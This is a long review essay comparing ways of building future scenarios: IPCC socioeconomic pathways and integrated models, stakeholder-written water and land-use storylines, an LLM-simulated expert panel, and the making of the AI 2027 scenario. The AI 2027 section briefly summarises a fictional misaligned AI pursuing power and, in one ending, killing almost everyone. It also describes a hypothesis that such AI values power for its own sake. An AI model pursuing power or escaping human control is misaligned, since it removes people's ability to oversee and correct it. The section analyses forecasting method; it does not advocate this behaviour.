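The new storylines are the *shared socioeconomic pathways* (SSPs). Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, list them as Sustainability (SSP1), Middle of the Road (SSP2), Regional Rivalry (SSP3), Inequality (SSP4) and Fossil-fuelled Development (SSP5). All five leave out new climate policy and damage from climate change, so that researchers can add these separately.

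SSP3 is a fragmented world of resurgent nationalism. Population grows fast outside the rich countries, education is poor, and the economy and technology advance slowly. Demographers turn the assumptions about population and education into birth and death rates for each country. Fan and colleagues' figures imply about 10 billion people in 2050.

The next step is income. An IAM typically calculates economic output from labour, capital and productivity, as Nappo explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026), using a Cobb-Douglas function:

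$$Y = A \times K^{a} \times L^{1-a}$$

Here *Y* is output, *A* productivity, *K* capital, *L* labour, and *a* the weight given to capital. In an invented example, SSP3 has 30% more people and workers than a middling world, 20% less capital, and 30% lower productivity. With *a* at 0.3, output is 0.7 × 0.8^0.3 × 1.3^0.7 = 0.79 times that of the middling world, and income per person is about 40% lower.

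SSP3 also assumes inefficient energy use and a preference for domestic fuels, which in some regions means coal, oil or gas. A modeller might read this as 40% more energy per dollar and 20% more carbon per unit of energy. The poorer world then emits about a third more than the middling one (0.79 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 1.33). Another modeller might settle on 10% more energy per dollar and the same 20% more carbon, and emissions would be only 4% higher. Land use requires similar judgements. SSP3 restricts trade, so countries must grow more of their own food, and the modeller has to decide how fast harvests per hectare improve before calculating how much forest farmers clear.

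The SSPs come with agreed figures for population and economic growth, so modelling teams start from the same numbers. Their energy and land use results still depend on each team's model. Under SRES, teams had to adjust their models afterwards to match a marker scenario.

Researchers then combine the five storylines with seven levels of forcing in a *scenario matrix*. Modellers add climate policy, usually a carbon price, to reach a lower level than a storyline would lead to by itself. Some of the 35 combinations have no scenario, and the sixth assessment's climate projections used eight. The matrix fixes the main weakness of the RCPs, because two scenarios that start from SSP3 share a population and a baseline economy, so comparing them can isolate the effect of climate policy. But the storylines stay the same however much the climate warms, so a drought cannot make SSP3 any poorer. The planners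 had expected the parallel process to handle such feedbacks better than the old one.

### Who makes the scenarios now

A steering committee selected the participants at Noordwijkerhout from a much larger number of applicants. More than 30% came from developing countries or economies in transition. Government officials, development lenders and non-governmental organizations attended alongside researchers.

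The lowest pathway shows that these users had some influence. The background paper for the meeting had proposed the IMAGE 2.9 run, but officials wanted to study the deepest cuts available. Participants therefore asked for IMAGE 2.6, in which carbon dioxide emissions fall to 7.6 billion tonnes in 2050, compared with 12.8 billion in IMAGE 2.9. Some modellers worried that no comparable model had reproduced this result and that it relied on unproven ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. The planners asked for a scientific review, and the run became RCP2.6 after passing it. This is better evidence of outside influence than anything in the SRES website consultation, and the influence was on a curve rather than a storyline. But the officials already understood such curves, so the episode is weak evidence about people who don't.

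The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, founded in November 2006, coordinated the work that followed. It had 37 member groups by 2008, so the process looked more open than a writing team of about 50 people. But two of its three founders had been SRES authors, and the 2022 history of the IPCC's scenarios describes a close-knit community that met almost every other month for several years. Most of the roughly 30 IAMs in the fifth assessment came from Europe, the United States and Japan. The IPCC meeting report attributes poorer countries' weak participation to a lack of money and trained specialists, and to more urgent problems that occupied the modellers they had.

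These models now largely determine which climate policies governments see as possible, and critics object that outsiders cannot easily inspect the assumptions. The main dispute is over scenarios that meet the 2 °C or 1.5 °C goals by removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, often by burning crops for energy and burying the carbon, though no industry does this at the required scale. Critics say the models rely on carbon removal because of how they represent technical progress, and because they look for the cheapest path and discount future costs.

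The discount rate can determine whether a least-cost model cuts emissions now or removes carbon later. In an invented example, avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50 and removing a tonne in 55 years costs $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as 300/1.05^55, or about $20, so the model chooses removal. At 1% it counts as about $174, so the model cuts emissions now. Someone who sees only the finished scenario may conclude that large-scale removal is unavoidable, when it resulted from the choice of discount rate.

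Critics also say that IAMs represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and that they barely cover economies that stop growing. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson has called them "the wrong tool for the job". Modellers have responded by documenting their models on a shared wiki and publishing more of their code. They also argue that many of the limitations are not built into the models and that they are working on them. This is fair for the discount rate, which anyone who can run the model can change. But if modellers seldom remove a limitation, it affects governments just as it would if it were built in. Nappo adds that numbers allow precise comparison of the models' assumptions and results, although he considers it an open question whether any single IAM scenario is more trustworthy than experts' foresight.

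Nappo draws lessons for the next assessment from how the IPCC now collects scenarios. Its working group on climate policy accepts any submission that covers the basic quantities and agrees with past data, with no limit on the number from each model. This spares the IPCC from choosing whose scenarios to assess, which helps it stay neutral on policy. But the collection represents some possibilities poorly and includes too little about individual countries. A team that submits many scenarios also carries more weight in any count, as A1 did in SRES. Most of the more than 2,000 global scenarios in the sixth assessment started from SSP2.

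One proposal is a *structured ensemble*, in which somebody decides in advance which combinations of assumptions to include. Another is a *living database*, which researchers would update between assessments. Nappo leans towards reform but warns of the risks for the IPCC. If the IPCC selected the combinations itself, it would have to defend the kind of choices it stopped making in 2006.

### Putting AI and digital technology into the SSPs

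The SSP storylines contain almost nothing about digital technology. Fan and colleagues found one mention, in SSP5, in connection with global institutions. Technology in the SSPs mostly means energy technology, and the thousands of scenarios the IPCC reviewed in 2022 have the same gap. Carlsen and colleagues argued in a 2024 commentary that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make the existing scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where several of them work.

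Fan and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a statistical model. They measured digital transformation with a United Nations index that combines telecommunications, education and online government services. Using data from 62 countries for 2003 to 2020, they estimated a relationship that has this general form:

$$D = c + b_1 G + b_2 R + b_3 P$$

*D* is a country's score on the index, *G* its income per person, *R* its spending on research and development, and *P* its population. The constant *c* varies by country and accounts for lasting differences such as culture and trust. The researchers then calculated *D* up to 2050 using each SSP's figures for income and population, and research spending that they estimated from economic growth.

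The researchers classed a country as having low digital transformation if its score was in the lower half of all the projected values. In 2050, such countries contain 5% of the sample's population in SSP5 and 45% in SSP3. When they extended the projection to 180 countries, the SSP3 share was 35%, or about 3.5 billion people. They advise caution about this figure because the original sample includes only two countries from sub-Saharan Africa, both richer than the regional average.

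The ranking of regions gives another reason for doubt. South Asia ranks sixth of twelve in SSP3, the poor, divided world, but tenth in SSP5, mainly because SSP5 assumes slower population growth there and a larger population raises a region's score in this model. It is hard to see why South Asia would really do better relative to other regions in a poor, divided world.

Fan and colleagues started with the model. They calculated the scores, then used an expert workshop to help interpret them as additions to the storylines. For SSP4, for example, they describe digital technology enriching the winning countries and firms while other people lose jobs and political influence.

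The result is a limited picture of AI. The data end two years before the release of ChatGPT, and a country can have good broadband, schools and government websites without much advanced AI. The model also extends past relationships smoothly, which rules out sudden breakthroughs. Most importantly, the equation uses income to determine digital transformation but leaves out any effect of digital transformation on income. The workshop experts thought the influence ran both ways, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

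So the model cannot test Carlsen and colleagues' main claim, that AI might change the drivers themselves. Testing it would require a feedback from AI to economic growth, as in GATE, an integrated assessment model built for AI. Each SSP's income path would then no longer be a fixed input. Fan and colleagues accept that a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence could require an entirely new scenario framework.

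## Water and land-use scenarios written with stakeholders and then modelled

Researchers wrote the IPCC's SRES storylines, and people outside their field had few chances to change them. In some studies of water and land use, the storylines are written by the people affected, such as farmers, water authorities and campaigners, and modellers then calculate the consequences. These studies are better evidence than SRES of whether stories get people involved, because the researchers recorded who attended, what they rewrote and how they rated the result.

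### Story and simulation

Joseph Alcamo, who had led the 1995 review of the IPCC's older scenarios, proposed the standard procedure in 2001. It is now called *story and simulation*, and its ten steps are built around a loop. A panel of stakeholders drafts the storylines, experts turn them into values for a model's inputs, and modelling teams run the model. The panel then revises the storylines based on the results, and the loop starts again.

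Suppose a panel writes that farmers in a river basin switch to thirstier crops. An expert enters this in a model as a 40% rise in irrigation demand, and the modelled river dries up every August. The panel might add water rationing to the story, or decide that the switch would stop before demand rose that much. Researchers can also ask the panel what seems wrong. IIASA (2014) describes how Amanda Palazzo and her colleagues did this after workshops on farming and food security in Nepal, Vietnam, Costa Rica and Colombia. They ran a model, asked participants whether the resulting scenarios looked credible, and then refined them.

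In 2008, Alcamo acknowledged that the assumptions behind a story often stay in its writers' heads, so nobody else can reproduce it, and that there is no direct way to turn words into numbers. The process is also slow. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011) report that a team starting from scratch can need years before it has a story and a model run to compare, in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, which evaluates the European water project SCENES.

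### SCENES and the future of Europe's water

SCENES held four workshops between September 2007 and January 2010. Its panel had about 35 people from companies, government, research and non-governmental organizations. Roughly 15 of them attended each of the three main workshops, along with a similar number of project experts. Only five panel members attended all three. At an introductory meeting, participants moved the scenarios' end date from 2025 to 2050, mainly so that climate change would matter.

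To save time, the panel began with the European versions of four scenarios from GEO-4, the United Nations Environment Programme's 2007 global outlook. These already had finished model runs when the participants wrote their stories, so SCENES was less story-first than the procedure suggests.

Participants later replaced most of the GEO-4 material they had received. The drafts from the first workshop kept the GEO-4 titles and parts of the text. After the second workshop, all four drafts had new titles and only one still contained any of that text. For example, participants found the draft of "Security First" "overly negative". It became "Fortress Europe", in which the European Union closes its borders, manages its resources strictly and survives.

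The panel clearly changed the text, but project experts made up half of each workshop, so it is impossible to tell from the drafts how much of the new text came from stakeholders. The four existing scenarios gave participants a head start, but participants struggled to understand their logic while writing new ones that had to be consistent with them, and this took longer than the organisers had planned.

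For the numbers, stakeholders filled in questionnaires on how population, GDP, technology and other drivers would change in seven regions. *Bridging the gap between qualitative and quantitative* (Bärlund, Flörke and colleagues, 2011) describes how modellers used the answers in WaterGAP, a global model of water resources and water use. Stakeholders also had a major say in choosing SRES's A2 scenario for the climate, because they wanted climate change to trigger social change in every story. Since all four stories use A2, they differ mainly in how much water people use. By 2050, total withdrawals rise in "Economy First" and "Fortress Europe" and fall in "Policy Rules" and "Sustainability Eventually".

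At the last workshop, participants tried *backcasting*. They started with a desirable state of Europe's water in 2050 and worked backwards to the actions that could bring it about in each of the four worlds. Thirteen stakeholders then completed a questionnaire:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the storylines | 85% yes |
| Satisfied with the strategies from backcasting | 54% yes |
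| Have used knowledge gained in the workshops | 77% yes |
| My ideas are represented in the outcome | 4.4 out of 5 |
| The knowledge is useful for my work | 3.9 out of 5 |
| The knowledge is useful for European water management | 3.2 out of 5 |

Thirteen people responded, so 85% is 11 people and 54% is seven. They answered right after working with the project's staff for three days, so they were probably being somewhat polite. The gap between 4.4 and 3.2 is more informative than either score. People felt the group had listened to them but were much less sure that the result would help anyone manage water.

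When participants named the most useful things they had learned, most mentioned the methods and models, including WaterGAP, and very few mentioned learning from other stakeholders. The panel seems to have enjoyed finding out how the modelling worked, which doesn't fit well with the view that stories engage people and models put them off.

Backcasting also exposed a contradiction that a water model would probably have missed. In two of the storylines, the EU's main water law, the Water Framework Directive, succeeds in parts of Europe, but in the backcasts that the same panel built on those storylines, it misses its goals everywhere, at least initially. Kok and colleagues thought they would need another workshop to resolve this.

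### From "strong increase" to a number

When a questionnaire uses a term like "strong increase", the modeller still has to decide what it means. In work funded by SCENES and a later project, Kok and other researchers had stakeholders decide this themselves using *fuzzy sets*. Unlike an ordinary set, where a 30% rise either counts as a strong increase or does not, a fuzzy set allows it to count to a degree between 0 and 1.

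In an invented example, five panel members state what they mean by a strong increase in irrigation demand by 2050:

| Member | Range |
|---|---|
| A | 20–40% |
| B | 30–50% |
| C | 30–60% |
| D | 40–80% |
| E | 50–100% |

The lowest figure is 20, the highest is 100, and the median of all ten is 45. The modeller draws a triangle that rises from 0 at 20% to 1 at 45% and falls back to 0 at 100%. A rise of 30% then belongs to "strong increase" to the degree (30 − 20)/(45 − 20) = 0.4. WaterGAP and similar models need a single value, so the modeller takes the triangle's centre of gravity:

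$$v = \frac{20 + 45 + 100}{3} = 55$$

Irrigation demand of 10 cubic kilometres a year therefore grows to 15.5.

Suppose the model shows rivers running dry, and E lowers the range to 50–70%. The highest figure is now D's 80%, the median stays at 45%, and the centre of gravity drops to about 48%. One person's revision has moved the input by seven percentage points because this method gives extreme answers a lot of weight. The panel could also keep its definitions and change the story to a "slight increase". If its members define that as 15%, the input falls by 40 points.

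IMPRESSIONS, another European project, used the method for food imports, with scientists standing in for stakeholders at the European level. A "high increase" meant 88% above the 2010 level, a "low increase" 22% above it and a "high decrease" 63% below it. A storyline with a low increase until 2055 and a high decrease by 2100 thus became +22% and then −63%. In a two-day workshop, participants had time to quantify only three or four variables, so the modellers still chose most of the numbers. Participants' ratings of their own confidence had no obvious connection with how reasonable their figures were.

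Kok and colleagues obtained values quickly, and these agreed fully with the wording of the stories. But the values changed a lot from one round to the next. The researchers concluded that stories and models need at least two rounds, and preferably three or more, before they match.

The method calculates each number from the word, so the full agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The changes between rounds matter more, because a team that stops after one round may publish values that its panel would soon have abandoned. Participants may have changed their answers because they had learned how a value affects the model. Different people may also have filled in the forms. This is hard to rule out because only five stakeholders attended all three main SCENES workshops. A third round helps because two rounds can show that the values changed, but not whether they are settling.

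### A dry valley in Spain

The Guadalentín is a small river basin in south-eastern Spain where farms and tourist resorts compete for scarce water. In 2002 and 2003, the European project MedAction held workshops there on the basin's future up to 2030, while modellers built a detailed land-use model of it. Kok and van Delden (2009) describe how they joined the workshop stories to the model in *Combining two approaches of integrated scenario development to combat desertification*. Because the stories and the model had been developed in parallel, the project did not follow Alcamo's story and simulation approach.

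The organisers looked for a broad group that included poets as well as officials and farmers. They invited about 35 people to the first workshop, and about 25 came. Most of the farmers stayed away because the venue was too far from the basin and the organisers had paid too little attention to the cropping calendar. More farmers came to the second workshop, after the organisers corrected both mistakes.

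Participants described two futures. In "Multiple Threats", tourism and rich farmers take the water and smallholders disappear. "Local Sustainability" combines ecotourism with small-scale farming. The researchers added "Running Dry", which leaves out the canal from the Ebro River that participants had assumed in both of their stories.

The stories added social causes that land-use models normally lack. Participants expected immigration to weaken the local culture, which would make local people leave and weaken it further. Farmers said their profession had lost its standing. After discussions with local partners, the researchers linked these ideas to parameters in the model. They rated the change in each parameter on a scale from three minuses to three pluses, and kept a baseline value wherever the stories gave no guidance. To represent the droughts in a European storyline, they cut annual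 rainfall by 40 millimetres in an area that gets only 200 to 300.

The model's results differed from the stories mainly on water. Local farmers had claimed that the Guadalentín "would be doomed" without the new canals, but in the "Running Dry" run more than 75% of irrigated farming could stay profitable. In "Multiple Threats", participants had expected tourism to dominate completely, but golf courses took up only a small share of the irrigated land in the model. They differed little on where change would happen. Participants had drawn a map of 2030, and the areas where they expected towns and tourism to spread, or farmers to abandon land, matched the model's almost completely. Kok and van Delden suggest that a team that only wants to picture the general changes may do so more cheaply by inviting people who think spatially.

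The 75% figure doesn't fully refute the farmers. In that run, the modellers gave farming priority over tourism by 1,000 to 1 in a shortage. They also left out the domino effect participants expected, in which some people leave the countryside for social reasons and others follow. The result shows that irrigation could be profitable, but local pessimism was partly about whether anyone would still want to farm. Kok and van Delden don't describe taking the figure back to the farmers, whose response would have been useful. They recommend a more iterative procedure for future work.

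The model's output also leaves out part of one story. The map for "Local Sustainability" looks much like the map for 2000 because the changes are in markets and attitudes rather than land use, so someone who saw only the map might conclude that nothing had happened.

Kok and van Delden describe both the workshops and the model as expensive, and each took years. MedAction planned the same series of workshops in four areas but completed it in only two.

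### The Jordan River and Lake Atitlán

In the Jordan River exercise, the panel's members came from Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian water agencies and ministries and from non-governmental organizations. Onigkeit, Alcamo and Luebkert-Alcamo (2011), in *The Story- and Simulation approach*, report that the panel chose two factors as the most important for the region's water up to 2050, economic development and the extent to which the parties share water. Their combinations gave four storylines:

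| | Parties share water | Parties divide water unilaterally |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic growth** | Willingness & Ability | Modest Hopes |
| **Recession** | Poverty & Peace | Suffering of the Weak & the Environment |

The stories brought politics into the scenarios. In "Modest Hopes", the economy grows although the parties do not cooperate, because foreign donors invest heavily to keep the political situation from deteriorating. A modeller working alone would be unlikely to include donors' fears among the drivers of water demand. The panel members' own governments can also influence whether water is shared, so the storylines could help them plan. Onigkeit and colleagues give no costs and no examples of the model correcting a story, so the exercise is better evidence of what stories can include than of what combining them with a model achieved.

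Nutrients from human activities pollute Lake Atitlán in Guatemala and feed blooms of algae. In *Multi-level storylines for participatory modeling*, Bou Nassar, Malard and colleagues (2021) worked with Mayan residents who speak three different languages. The residents told their stories aloud, since some read little or not at all. The researchers turned the stories into diagrams of causes and effects, which became the structure of a model with parts for agriculture, tourism and environmental awareness.

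Bou Nassar and colleagues object that the usual method of starting with two outside drivers neglects the feedbacks that keep a problem going. In SCENES, the panel could change WaterGAP's inputs, but modellers had already written its equations. The residents at Atitlán could influence which relationships the model would contain. This is an advantage of starting with stories that a team beginning with a finished model cannot offer. By the researchers' own assessment, the approach helped marginalized people take part.

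### What the projects can't separate

None of these projects isolates the effect of writing stories before modelling. *Creating local storylines for climate mitigation and adaptation with policymakers across Europe* (2025) makes the usual case for participation, arguing that scenarios gain credibility, legitimacy and relevance when diverse groups help to develop them. But a team could also invite diverse groups to discuss a finished model. If participants in a story-first project are satisfied, it may be because they were invited, because the facilitators were skilled or because they had three days of conversation, and any of these could also be true of a model-first exercise.

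The starting material also makes the order of stories and models less clear. The SCENES panel rewrote scenarios that already had model runs, and the Guadalentín stories drew on storylines for Europe and the Mediterranean. Participants' access to the model varies too. CLIMSAVE, a European project on adapting to climate change, planned three sets of workshops each for Europe and Scotland. Participants would write storylines and comment on a mock-up of the project's modelling platform in the first set, then use the platform to explore impacts and adaptation in the later sets. Harrison, Holman and Berry (2015), in *Assessing cross-sectoral climate change impacts, vulnerability and adaptation*, argue that people can lose trust when researchers fix the scenarios, the numbers and the outputs in advance. If they are right, participants' control over the process matters more than whether stories or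 models come first, and letting people change a model's inputs might earn as much trust as letting them write a story.

IMPRESSIONS provides one small comparison between numbers from models and numbers from stakeholders. In Central Asia, stakeholders' figures for economic growth produced two very extreme scenarios. The researchers offered the stakeholders trends from models, but they preferred their own. The researchers used the stakeholders' trend up to the limit of what the impact models could represent. People may well be attached to numbers they have produced themselves, but this case doesn't show whether the stakeholders would have accepted the models' trends if they had seen those first.

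Van Bruggen (2017), in *Transformative Modeling*, reviewed how modellers involve stakeholders and interviewed 23 modellers. She found that some approaches have different names but are nearly the same, and that modellers are sometimes unaware of similar methods in other fields. She recommends defining a few approaches that really differ and studying them systematically, because researchers cannot otherwise learn which works in which context.

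To test the order of work, such a study could recruit many panels in the same way and randomly assign half to write storylines before seeing any model results and half to start from the results. All would have the same facilitators, the same model and the same number of revisions. Researchers could then compare how much of the text came from stakeholders and how much the model's inputs changed. One panel per group would not be enough, because the personalities of fifteen people could easily affect the results more than the order did. The cost of a single panel probably explains much of the lack of good evidence.

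### A panel of simulated experts

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) propose replacing human panels with a language model that plays all the participants. They argue that human panels are small and expensive, can be dominated by a few members, and rarely record dissent.

Their test case is Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts choose 15 factors with three possible states each and judge how each state of one factor affects each state of the others. This takes 1,890 judgements, which would exhaust most human panels. A computer then searches for consistent combinations of states with a version of cross-impact balance, the method Schweizer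 applied to SRES. Next, the language model plays a panel of stakeholders, who weigh criteria such as public acceptance against the speed of construction and select a pathway. Finally, it plays experts who turn the pathway into inputs for an energy model.

The experts also state their confidence in each judgement, and the computer varies the less certain ones more. Judgements are scored from −3 to +3. If random errors follow a normal distribution, a score of +2 with the lowest confidence turns negative in about 9% of draws for 2025 and about 19% for 2050, when the method assumes errors 50% larger. A researcher can check whether a pathway depends on a few uncertain judgements, and can trace those judgements in more than 250,000 words of transcripts. This partly solves Alcamo's problem of reproducibility, and repeated runs need little extra effort.

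But a single language model plays all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people who have worked in different jobs. Ross and Ross instruct them to argue and not to converge too quickly, so the amount of dissent partly reflects the prompt. Running the panel a hundred times would show how much the language model's answers vary, but it would not remove a bias present in every run. Researchers could test the judgements by having human experts fill in the same table without seeing the simulated scores.

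Even a close match would provide no evidence about engagement, because with simulated stakeholders no farmer learns how the model works and no official can change a title or reject a draft as too negative. If a simulated stakeholder accepts a new power line, a planner still knows little about whether the residents will.

Ross and Ross let people step in at any stage, so a team could use the simulated panel to prepare a first draft for a human panel. The experience of SCENES suggests that this would save less time than the team might hope. Participants in SCENES also started from someone else's scenarios, took longer than expected to understand them, and then replaced most of the text.

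## AI 2027: a story and its models written in parallel

In the water projects, stakeholders wrote the stories and modellers did the calculations. For *AI 2027*, one small team worked on both at once. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, published the scenario in April 2025, and it is probably the most widely read story about AI's near future.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2027 its AI systems become able to do nearly all of its programming, and China steals a copy of one. The systems then speed up AI research, including the research that improves them, in a period forecasters call *takeoff*. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, researchers have noticed signs that the systems are misaligned (pursuing goals their developers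 did not intend). A committee of company and government leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design and people survive, though a few may hold most of the power.

### From a workshop exercise to a scenario

The forerunner of AI 2027 is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, published as a blog post in 2021. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he recalled that it had probably begun as a couple of hours' writing at a remote workshop on the future of AI. Some participants described a day in the life of an invented character. Kokotajlo instead listed events with dates, then expanded the list over roughly two months of half-time work.

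The post has held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo anticipated AI that reasons in written steps, sweeping limits on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists some of the errors. Kokotajlo expected the export limits in mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

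This record helped make AI 2027 credible. But it is only one forecast, and people remember it because it did well. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written something equally accurate, but most of them were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If he is right, the record mainly shows that he knew the field, and is weak evidence that stories forecast better than plain lists of predictions. He does say the format made him think of new questions. Going year by year, he had to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when millions of users asked, and what companies would then train them to say.

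AI 2027 took far more work, by his estimate five people working full-time for more than half a year. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, began the first draft in January 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student, contributed part-time. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped this practice scenario and did it all again.

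When the second version reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team paused to run tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. The scenario's front page puts the number of exercises at about 25, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page puts it at more than 30. In one game, players asked their AI systems to design a reliable lie detector for humans. With it, each government could check whether the other was keeping to a treaty, and the president could test his own staff for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had thought of this before. The team considered using one game's events as the plot, but wrote its own and borrowed ideas from the games.

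More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft, including congressional staff and people from Washington think tanks. The team had no model of politics, so it relied on these staff and think tank people for political developments. In an earlier draft, a California AI safety bill became law. After the real bill failed, the team wrote a future with no meaningful regulation.

The team also had to decide how much drama to include. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland explains that a story built from the likeliest development at every step will probably be calmer than the real world. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team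 should perhaps have included more such events, but it had no rule for deciding which ones or how many.

Alexander then rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. Avin's warning that fiction writers need to entertain applies less here, because other people had already decided what would happen. But a vivid account can still make an unlikely event seem more probable than a dull account would.

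The team wrote the race ending first. It then went back and wrote a hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, partly to find out what success would require and partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was certain of doom. It first tried a version in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but nobody could make the politics believable, so in the published slowdown a few months are enough. Lifland accepts that this involves luck. A model of takeoff speeds could not have revealed this political difficulty, because it doesn't include governments.

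### What the five supplements did

The website also contains five research supplements. Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct, partly from memory, how each had affected the story, and Lifland also discussed this with AXRP. The supplements had quite different roles.

The *compute forecast* estimates how much computing power AI companies will have. The team produced a first version in early 2024 and put the figures from this and later versions directly into the story. In the story, AI has 38 GW of power worldwide at the end of 2026, and OpenBrain has 6 GW. This part of the project was model-first. It was also easy to keep up to date, because modest changes in the number of gigawatts rarely affect the plot.

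The *AI goals forecast* has no equations. The team did not know what a misaligned AI would want, so it wrote down several hypotheses and used the most likely one for OpenBrain's AI. In this hypothesis, an AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team therefore took a central point of the plot from this supplement, even though it thought the hypothesis was probably wrong.

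The *security forecast* assesses how well companies protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and that a thief needs in order to copy it. It confirmed that China would probably manage to steal the weights and guided details of the story such as the cyberattacks. It led to no large changes in the story, so it was partly an input and partly a check.

The *takeoff forecast* estimates how long it takes to get from automated programming to superintelligence. For the practice scenario, the team used a simplified version of Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Its own later model determined the story's milestones, such as the first superhuman coder and the first superhuman AI researcher, and how much AI speeds up research at each. The story gives this speedup as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half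 without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think an early version of the model may also have changed how fast the milestones follow one another, but they aren't sure. They were still working on the model just before publication, when it served mostly as a check.

The *timelines forecast* estimates when AI will first do all the work of the best programmers. The story's date came from Kokotajlo, who in early 2024 thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. He based this on general arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks and on a very rough version of what later became one of the timelines models. The published timelines models came later and, like the takeoff model, served mainly to check the story.

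### The dispute over whether the models generated the story

Alexander argued in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". One critic replied to such claims that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense, and that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn this. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the scenario's website, compared the timelines work to a rough calculation that a writer does in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. He thought the supplements should ideally include this caveat at the top.

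Kokotajlo called the critic's claim false and found Habryka's description more accurate, though he thought it understated the models' role. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the five supplements as one. The critic is wrong about the compute and AI goals supplements, which the team imported into the story. Habryka is close to right about the timelines supplement, which got the most attention. Lifland, who wrote much of it, told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

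Kokotajlo's best defence is that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. That makes the model a check on the story, but an easy one to pass. Its two published versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, and nobody had decided in advance how late a date would have forced a rewrite. The check also wasn't independent, since the same people wrote the story and chose the model's inputs. The team did get separate forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, which reduces this problem somewhat.

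The timelines model probably changed its own author's mind more than it changed the story. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two men's medians for AGI, by which they mean AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
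| December 2024 (main round of comments) | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved seven years earlier while he was working on the scenario. He attributes part of this to early versions of the model, which gave earlier dates than he had expected, and part to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon. On the day of publication, he still thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2030, three years later than in the scenario.

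### Why the story kept 2027

In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed for the timelines model. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it, because this would have taken a lot of extra time and, in Kokotajlo's view, would not really have changed the implications. The team mentioned the new median in a footnote.

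This is the clearest effect of the order of work in the project. The team had chosen the date first and then written each period as a consequence of the one before, so changing the date would have meant changing nearly every chapter. Lifland says that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would also have been very laborious. The compute figures stayed flexible because little depended on them. The SRES team had faced a similar choice when the United Nations lowered its population projections, and it also left its targets unchanged. Working in parallel did let Kokotajlo's team discover the mismatch before publication, but by then the team didn't think it was worth correcting.

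Kokotajlo's claim about the implications is only partly convincing. The race with China and the risk of misaligned AI would look much the same a year later. But a takeoff in 2028 would happen during an American presidential campaign, and the companies would have another year of new data centres, so the vote on whether to slow down might well go differently.

The team could still defend 2027 as its *mode*, the single most likely year, although it was no longer anyone's *median*, the date with half the probability on either side. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If this forecaster writes a story in which AGI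 arrives in 2027, there is a 70% chance that it will actually arrive later.

Few readers could have worked out that 2027 was the team's mode and that its medians were later. The year was in the title, and the front page described the scenario as the team's "best guess". A passage in the story still calls the progress of 2027 "roughly our median guess", though this may refer to its speed and not to the date. Alexander's launch post did have the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team didn't add a note explaining the distinction to the front page until November 2025.

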